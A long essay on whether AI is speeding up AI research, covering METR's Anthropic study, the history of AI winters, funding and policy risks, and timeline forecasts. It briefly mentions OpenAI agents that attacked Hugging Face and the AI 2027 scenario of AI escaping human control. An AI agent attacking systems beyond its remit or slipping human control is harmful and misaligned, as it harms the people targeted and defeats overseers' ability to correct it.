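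The result surprised some experts, including METR and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. METR had expected diminishing returns and dependence on compute to prevent much acceleration unless other inputs grew remarkably, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

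METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, but warns that this number is very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

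Anthropic's staff told METR that research was speeding up mainly because AI was assisting people, rather than working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought, and finishing individual tasks 12 times as fast does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

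A doubled pace is still evidence about bottlenecks. If λ is below 1, doubling the growth rate takes more than double the research effort. At a λ of 0.6, it takes about 3.2 times the effort, and AI could supply that only if less than a third of the work had stayed at its old speed. The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and some of the extra effort came from elsewhere, but METR's finding looks hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can't speed up half of all research.

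METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and further information might have changed it again. Even if METR is right, its conclusion covers only one year of a forecast that spans decades.

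The redactions went well beyond the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but considered it hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

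Despite the redactions, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, which include a criticism of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration then under way. METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, although it accepts access to their models. Its judgement deserves considerable trust here, but the public has to rely on it far more than METR thinks ideal. Even with all the data, METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret it.

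The headline figure could be too high, because the index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further by the end of the study, and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become, so the figure could also be too low. METR's range for the true acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider than the statistical interval because of doubts like these.

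### Other reasons for a faster pace

The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 was about as large. From April of that year, the best score on the Epoch AI index rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. People invented reasoning models, and AI systems did very little research at the time, so a doubling of pace doesn't prove that a feedback loop is at work. METR's case depends on its evidence about what Anthropic's researchers were doing, most of which the public can't see.

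Spending could also explain the faster pace. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the growth model, inputs that grow at a constant rate produce steady progress, so they can explain a faster pace only if their growth has sped up. One input is clearly growing faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

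Whether to credit the acceleration to AI or to money is partly a matter of definition, because the agents do the work but the company pays for every hour of it. The distinction affects how long the acceleration can last. A company can raise the share of its computing that goes to AI researchers from 0.1% to 10%, but it can't repeat that hundredfold increase. After that, it needs better agents, more chips or cheaper chips. An acceleration that depends on spending ever more on agents would look the same for a year or two as one that sustains itself.

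OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss is useful here because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the record in November 2026 as part of a proposal for limiting the pace of development. It shows how badly each base model predicts a sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki uses the term perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options.

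The loss barely changed for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the blog thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 predicted the code little better than GPT-4 had, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and dropped sharply by GPT-6.2, and an internal model that OpenAI has not released does better still. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

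This answers one objection to the evidence from Anthropic, which is that a company can raise its scores on mathematics and programming tests by giving models more practice on similar problems. Such practice can't lower a loss measured before reinforcement learning begins, so the faster pace extends to the first stage of training, at least for predicting code.

The sevenfold figure is weaker evidence of AI's contribution. It compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI made very little progress on pretraining, so almost any improvement would look fast. The loss alone also doesn't show whether the company used better methods or trained larger models. The measurement may be unreliable too, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the numbers if it did not correct for this, and it admits that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby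 Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. The thezvi post considers that possible but unlikely.

If OpenAI was catching up on work it had neglected, the loss should fall more slowly again within a few models. If AI systems are finding improvements that people would have taken years to find, the loss should keep falling quickly even when the company's spending on chips and agents grows no faster than before.

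## Why progress has stalled before and what could stall it again

Whether AI is speeding up because of better agents or heavier spending, further progress depends on continued funding, and AI research has lost its sponsors before. In the usual account of an AI winter, researchers promise more than they can deliver, governments or companies fund the work, the results disappoint, and the funders spend their money elsewhere.

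Early AI researchers relied on promises because they had little to sell. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that they had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations.

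### Two damaging reports

Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported it for about a decade when their joint working group set up a committee, ALPAC, to review it in 1964 (Hutchins 1996). ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), said that no machine had translated a general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon. According to the translation company Pangeanic, one of the report's cost comparisons showed that a human translator was cheaper for a document with more than 20 readers, presumably because every reader lost time struggling with the machine's version.

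American funding for machine translation dried up, but some research continued. Nelson (1967) lists projects from the following year at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA, and Wayne State University also kept working on it.

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, which he formed in two months. His survey was published with other scientists' comments in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but was much more critical of the work meant to join them into a general science of machine intelligence. He found that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers once promised.

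Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program plans by searching through sequences of actions, with ten options at each step. A 20-step plan has 10^20 possible sequences, and a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further ahead. Programs did well when people built in detailed knowledge of one subject. DENDRAL, for example, could work out the structure of chemical compounds, but the knowledge built into it was useless for anything else.

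Lighthill also thought that recognising handwritten characters was completely out of reach, though computers now do it routinely. He was right that the methods of 1972 would not scale, but their limits were poor evidence about methods nobody had developed yet.

British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the Lighthill report of 1973. According to Haigh, the Science Research Council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. American funding fell partly because Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the defence research agency ARPA in 1973 from paying for work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, so a change in defence policy could hurt the field however well the research was going.

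### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Many accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises*, describes the field's history as a cycle driven by promises, in which busts have always followed booms. Haigh argues that the 1970s don't fit this pattern. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, growing much faster than the society as a whole. Books also mentioned artificial intelligence increasingly often.

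Neither figure measures funding, and a student can join a society in the same year that a laboratory loses its grant. Haigh accepts that the most famous laboratories, which had received large contracts with few conditions, suffered most from any cuts. Their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, so later accounts may have mistaken their bad years for the whole field's. The evidence best fits a loss of funding at a few rich centres while the rest of the field kept growing.

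### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Historians agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC used an expert system named XCON to turn customers' requirements into instructions for building their machines. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

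Start-ups sold software for building such systems. Other companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, a programming language popular in AI. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) covers two of them, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. Governments funded AI too, partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency promised Congress military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test. It assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

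The following year Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to colleagues, in which the vehicles failed, the start-ups closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Much of this came true. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, which *A History of AI* attributes to cheaper workstations from Sun. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle.

Companies that bought expert systems to replace scarce experts found that they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work, an expense few other companies could afford. Start-ups were selling relational databases at about the same time, and these had also begun with bold and disputed ideas, but they became a lasting industry. Hype alone was therefore not enough to cause the bust in expert systems, which most buyers also found too expensive to maintain.

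Haigh describes the following period as a two-decade slump. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak, and no work in AI won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

### Less money, better machines

AI capabilities kept improving even when funding fell. DARPA's speech-recognition research progressed well, and the Navlab project it funded at Carnegie Mellon laid an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the worst years of the American downturn. Researchers also kept developing neural networks under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and this work led to the revival of the 2010s.

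A loss of funding would slow frontier research sooner today than in the past, because the research now needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. But existing models would be easier to keep in use than expert systems were. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). About two thirds of its computing bill went on training, research and internal use. Such a company could cut research drastically and still sell the models it has.

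### Fixed bills and uncertain sales

The finances look less secure. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries a Reuters report on a confidential Anthropic prospectus that Reuters saw in September. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the computing. That share consists of agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, worth $414 billion together. Most of the rest is a deal with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion, which is largely cancellable at 90 days' notice.

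By 10 November the commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of the newer total extends to 2045, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $68 billion it would take in over a year if quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion.

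The company can pay that bill. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in November it raised more than $100 billion by selling shares. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic needs much higher sales to afford that for long. Many of its customers pay only for what they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so they could cut their spending far more quickly than Anthropic can.

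Some suppliers share this risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company to buy equipment from Broadcom, Anthropic's chip supplier, and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom guarantees that the lenders will recover 72.5% of the outstanding amount, and it pays whatever part of that the sale of the equipment doesn't cover. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that such guarantees may concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

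The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). These qualities make trouble in one place more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

Share prices had already fallen. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* reports another fall on 4 December. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on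 Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions concerns about capital spending, weaker demand and returns.

Yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on 19 November, while US indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors had become less willing to pay high prices for AI companies in general, but they would still fund a leading developer.

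The biggest difference from earlier booms is the number of customers. Close to 12,000 organisations now pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. Expert systems had paying customers too, and Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that busts like theirs reduce research funding as well as commercial investment. But in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered all its operating costs, including research. If outside funding stopped, the company would probably have to stop expanding its research long before it had to end it.

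### Votes, export rules and lawsuits

Earlier sponsors withdrew because AI worked less well than they had hoped, but some of today's opponents want to restrict it because they think it works too well or because they don't want to live near data centres. On 3 November US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Companies can build elsewhere, but they already have trouble finding enough power, and losing a site can delay a project further. The effect would be much larger if whole states adopted similar restrictions.

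Chip export controls slow some developers more than others. Since 19 November, US rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The best Chinese models are already some months behind the best American ones, so the controls would do little to slow progress at the frontier.

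A court order could slow progress a great deal. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings of catastrophe, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. It would be surprising if one state's business law halted a national industry, and the companies would surely appeal. California's own suit against OpenAI is about a single incident, the Hugging Face break-in.

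### Developers who want to slow down

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that as AI does more of the work of building AI, progress could become too fast for people to control, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He proposes first placing outside evaluators in each company, then agreeing on limits in democratic countries and, if possible, coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

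This would slow progress rather than halt it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

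Anthropic's contracts make a long delay expensive. Its commitments of $70.7 billion a year come to about $8 billion every six weeks, regardless of what it trains. It could recover some of this by using spare training chips to serve customers, since demand exceeds its capacity. Years of slower sales growth would be harder to make up for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the share listing that the company would not bend to business pressure. That promise would face a real test when the larger bills come due.

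Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, the public would see a stall while the companies' internal models kept improving.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown. He wants the US to move as fast as it can without releasing unsafe products, and regards the choice between speed and safety as a false one, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. But Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that he also thinks a laboratory that has lost control of its work can slow down or stop without waiting for the government. So he and Amodei disagree mainly about whether the whole industry should slow down together. Nvidia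 profits from the construction boom, which is a reason to be cautious about his confidence but doesn't refute his argument.

President Trump argues that a slowdown would give China an advantage, which is a strong objection to a long American slowdown that China doesn't join. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. A lead of some months is enough for a short delay, but it would not cover two years unless the chip controls slowed Chinese developers by a similar amount.

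Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expects politics to defeat the plan, because Trump refused and Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". But Trump hasn't refused all oversight. Amodei points out that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### How long a trough could last

The table gives rough judgements of what each cause could do on its own.

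| Cause | Likely depth | Likely length |
|---|---|---|
| Investors withdraw | Research stops expanding or shrinks; existing models stay in use | Two to five years |
| Current methods stop yielding gains | Little progress, whatever companies spend | Possibly decades |
| Local votes against data centres | Slightly slower growth in computing | Months to two years per project |
| Chip export controls | Large for Chinese developers, small at the frontier | As long as the rules last |
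| Court order against developers | Near halt at the companies it covers | Months to a few years, depending on appeals |
| Agreed slowdown | Slower gains, but no halt | One to two years |

The estimate for a withdrawal by investors is based on construction times. Large data centres and chip factories take two to five years to build, so an industry that stopped ordering them would need roughly that long to recover after funding returned. The chips already installed would keep working in the meantime, and if a developer went bankrupt, others could buy its equipment cheaply.

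The AI winter of the 1980s lasted longer because the methods had limits that better funding alone could not fix. Neural networks did not return to prominence until the 2010s. There is little sign of a similar limit today on work that software can check, but the risk is greater for work that depends on judgement, because it is harder to score in training.

Several causes could also reinforce each other. Anthropic and its suppliers have signed contracts that assume years of rising sales, so a two-year slowdown could turn into a longer one if customers stopped increasing their spending while the companies' bills kept growing.

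## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Forecasters predict when AI will reach a given level of capability by extending a trend, modelling the inputs to progress, or asking people for their judgement. Any date they give includes a guess about slowdowns, even if they don't state it.

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what causes it, by assuming that the causes will keep working at the same rate. That assumption is often fair for a year or two, but the trend can't be used to predict when that rate will change.

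Modelling the inputs to AI development can give some warning of changes in progress. The forecaster predicts spending, chips and research effort, then uses their past relationship with capability to estimate future capability. That relationship can change, as it did after Whitfill and colleagues built their compute-slowdown model. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes an older forecast of this kind. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. For that forecast to come true, somebody must also work out how to program such a computer, which Moore's law does not help predict.

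People can weigh evidence that nobody has measured, but someone has to decide whose judgement to trust. A common choice is superforecasters, who earned the title by making accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate on such questions over several years. Nobody knows whether this skill extends to predictions about AI in 2050, because those can't be scored until then.

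### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's record for public models in November 2026 was a time horizon of 27 hours. If horizons double every d months, the record 48 months later will be

H = 27 × 2^(48/d) hours

If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double 13.3 times by November 2030, growing by a factor of about 10,300. The table also extends the calculation to 2050.

| Doubling time | Basis | November 2030 | November 2050 |
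|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest estimate | 279,000 hours (140 working years) | 3 × 10^25 hours |
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 3,100 hours (a year and a half) | 7 × 10^13 hours |
| 12 months | A hypothetical slowdown | 430 hours (two and a half months) | 450 million hours |

The fastest and slowest projections for 2030 differ by a factor of 650. Errors in the starting point matter far less, since the plausible range around 27 hours is a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the older trend's doubling time as 196 days, or about six and a half months, but rounds it to seven. Using the unrounded figure raises the projection from 3,100 hours to 4,700.

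The results for 2050 have little practical meaning. The world's roughly 3.5 billion workers put in about 7 trillion hours a year, so the middle row implies a single task that would occupy all of them for nine years. The measure may break down well before 2050. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* questions whether a time horizon still makes sense beyond several weeks of full-time work. Several people can usually divide up a project of many weeks, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. Even the slowest row for 2030, at nearly eleven 40-hour weeks, is in this doubtful range.

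A more basic difficulty is that growth towards a ceiling can look exponential for a long time. In the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate is

r × (1 − x/K)

where x is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still at 99% of its full rate. At METR's current pace, time horizons would rise from 1% of the ceiling to half of it in two years, and after the first of those years growth would still be at 90% of its full rate. Measurements as noisy as METR's could easily miss the change. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, note that frictions typically bend fast growth into an S-shape, but that nobody knows when this will happen to AI research done by AI.

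Some trends fail within months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, uses Anthropic's revenue to show how extreme a naive extrapolation can be. In May 2026 revenue was running at $47 billion a year, after growing at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. If that growth had continued, revenue would have reached an annual rate of about $143 billion by mid-August and matched the output of the whole world in early 2028. The actual annual rate in the third quarter was $68 billion.

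### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for the 2040s

Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, points out that no benchmark measures AI's ability to automate remote work, meaning all work people can do from a computer at home. Labour's share of the US economy has barely moved, and extending that trend would put full automation a century or more away.

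Erdil prefers to extrapolate from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, because it reflects what AI is worth to the companies that buy computing for it. Remote workers worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year, while sales of Nvidia's AI chips were about $100 billion in 2024. Those sales would need to grow 200-fold, or nearly eight doublings, to match the wages. At the average growth rate of recent years, that would take seven or eight years.

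Very fast revenue growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, has doubled at most twice since. Erdil therefore assumes that Nvidia's growth rate will fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes about 43% longer than the one before, seven doublings take 26 years instead of seven. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

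In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave the date as 2045. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize with Erdil, expects it about five years sooner. By his count, AI has gained a major new ability, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning about mathematics and code, about every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in training compute. Several may still be missing, including coherence over long tasks and the ability to act independently. If the economy can afford only three or four more tenfold increases in compute, that growth may end before models gain them all.

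These estimates are already more optimistic than Erdil's earlier median of 40 years for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, as recorded in *AI Timelines*.

Events since 2025 count against parts of the argument. The longest time horizon for public models has risen from about an hour to 27 hours with far less than a thousandfold increase in compute, so coherence over long tasks has improved with much less compute than Besiroglu's rule implies. Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise in revenue per chip, but according to Wiblin, the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although much better chips were available. It is too early to judge Erdil's main claim, that growth this fast rarely lasts.

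### Scenarios for the 2030s

In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, extrapolated several trends to 2030. They expected a training run of 10^29 FLOP, AI revenue of several hundred billion dollars a year and perhaps 4% annual economic growth, double the usual rate in rich countries. After that, they said, growth in AI could slow sharply because each expansion takes longer to build, or automation could raise output, which would pay for more automation.

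One group of forecasters estimated that all mental work would be automated in 2034 or 2035. One of them gave a 90% interval that began in 2027 and ended between 2045 and 2050. They admitted that their method was crude, because they had to guess how much more compute the remaining tasks would need than the 2030 training run.

Tasks that can be done entirely remotely take up about 30% of American working time, so automating them over a decade might raise growth to 10% a year. Going much further would probably require robots, and the two disagreed about how quickly companies could build them. By 2040 the forecast was no longer usable. They defined explosive growth as an average of 30% a year for at least five years, which would make an economy 3.7 times as large after five years. Ordinary 2% growth would enlarge it by 10% over the same period, so a single forecast halfway between the two would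 describe neither outcome.

Genewein and colleagues avoid relying on one date because of the same problem. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Companies could then run 10 billion copies of a model for each copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

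The study does not treat this as a prediction of what those copies could do. Capability might rise by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute, or it might rise in proportion to effective compute, and the two assumptions lead to very different outcomes. The study describes four ways that AI could pass from roughly the level of a median person to that of a large organisation of experts. Developers could scale up existing methods, invent new ones, combine many AI systems into a collective, or let AI improve itself. All four could happen together, but the study also accepts that current methods may reach their limits by about 2030.

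### A panel of experts and a poll of insiders

The most careful recent survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered its first survey in the summer of 2025, so it can track how their views changed.

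One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. The institute defined it as a system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

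Respondents estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A forecaster who gave exactly the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. That chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s, though 2050 is easily misread as the date when it does.

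The wording also makes the forecast dates later. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but fell short in one other office job would not qualify. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. Questions about what a panel will agree on are hard to interpret, even for the people who write them. Comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report on an earlier survey after critics found an error of this kind.

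People who build the models expect much faster progress than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff expected that AI could do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expected 28%. The public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44% by September, two months before Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so people may disagree about whether that proof would count.

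Access to better models doesn't fully explain why Anthropic staff's forecasts differ from the public's, because the two groups gave similar answers about what AI can already do. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought that AI could already plan, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

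Anthropic's employees may be right, since they see new models first. But they also benefit if investors share their expectations, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to work there. Some of their answers are extreme even for optimistic forecasters. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median employee's answers implied economic growth of 17.1% in 2030. Sevilla and Edelman, who expected critics to call them insane, forecast 10% by 2035.

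### Errors in both directions

Early forecasters expected machines that could do everything far too soon. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast covered only organisations. *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) widened it, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Four decades after that deadline, they still can't. Simon had little past progress to extrapolate from, only a handful of programs that could prove theorems and play games.

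Others expected too little because they mistook the limits of existing methods for permanent ones. In 2013 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that automation depended on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency in advance. Epoch AI points out that models that learn from data have since made that assumption obsolete.

Recent forecasts about benchmarks and mathematics have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In the podcast, Sevilla and Edelman thought AI would most likely solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, with people guiding it. By December 2026, researchers using AI had resolved dozens of well-known problems, and no training run had come near 10^29 FLOP. One of the two had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within five years would not be very surprising, which was closer to what happened.

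The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious about a much shorter period. In April 2026, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's November chart puts the same model at 4 hours. The experts also gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave even odds for 2028. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the best public models' 80% horizons are already above five hours and, at the pace METR currently measures, will pass eight early in 2027.

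By contrast, forecasts of how soon AI will take over whole jobs have often been too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI taking over AI research and then accelerating beyond human control. According to Naam, the scenario has models completing, by about now, software tasks that take people months. The longest task length METR has measured for a model is 27 hours. An unreleased model would have to be more than nine months ahead of the public ones to handle a task that takes a person one working month. For real research tasks inside AI companies, Naam finds that the scenario overstated the length of tasks models can complete by a factor of more than 100.

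However, AI sped up research earlier than the scenario predicted. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and the thezvi blog notes that this came several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. AI could still do much less of the work alone than the scenario predicted.

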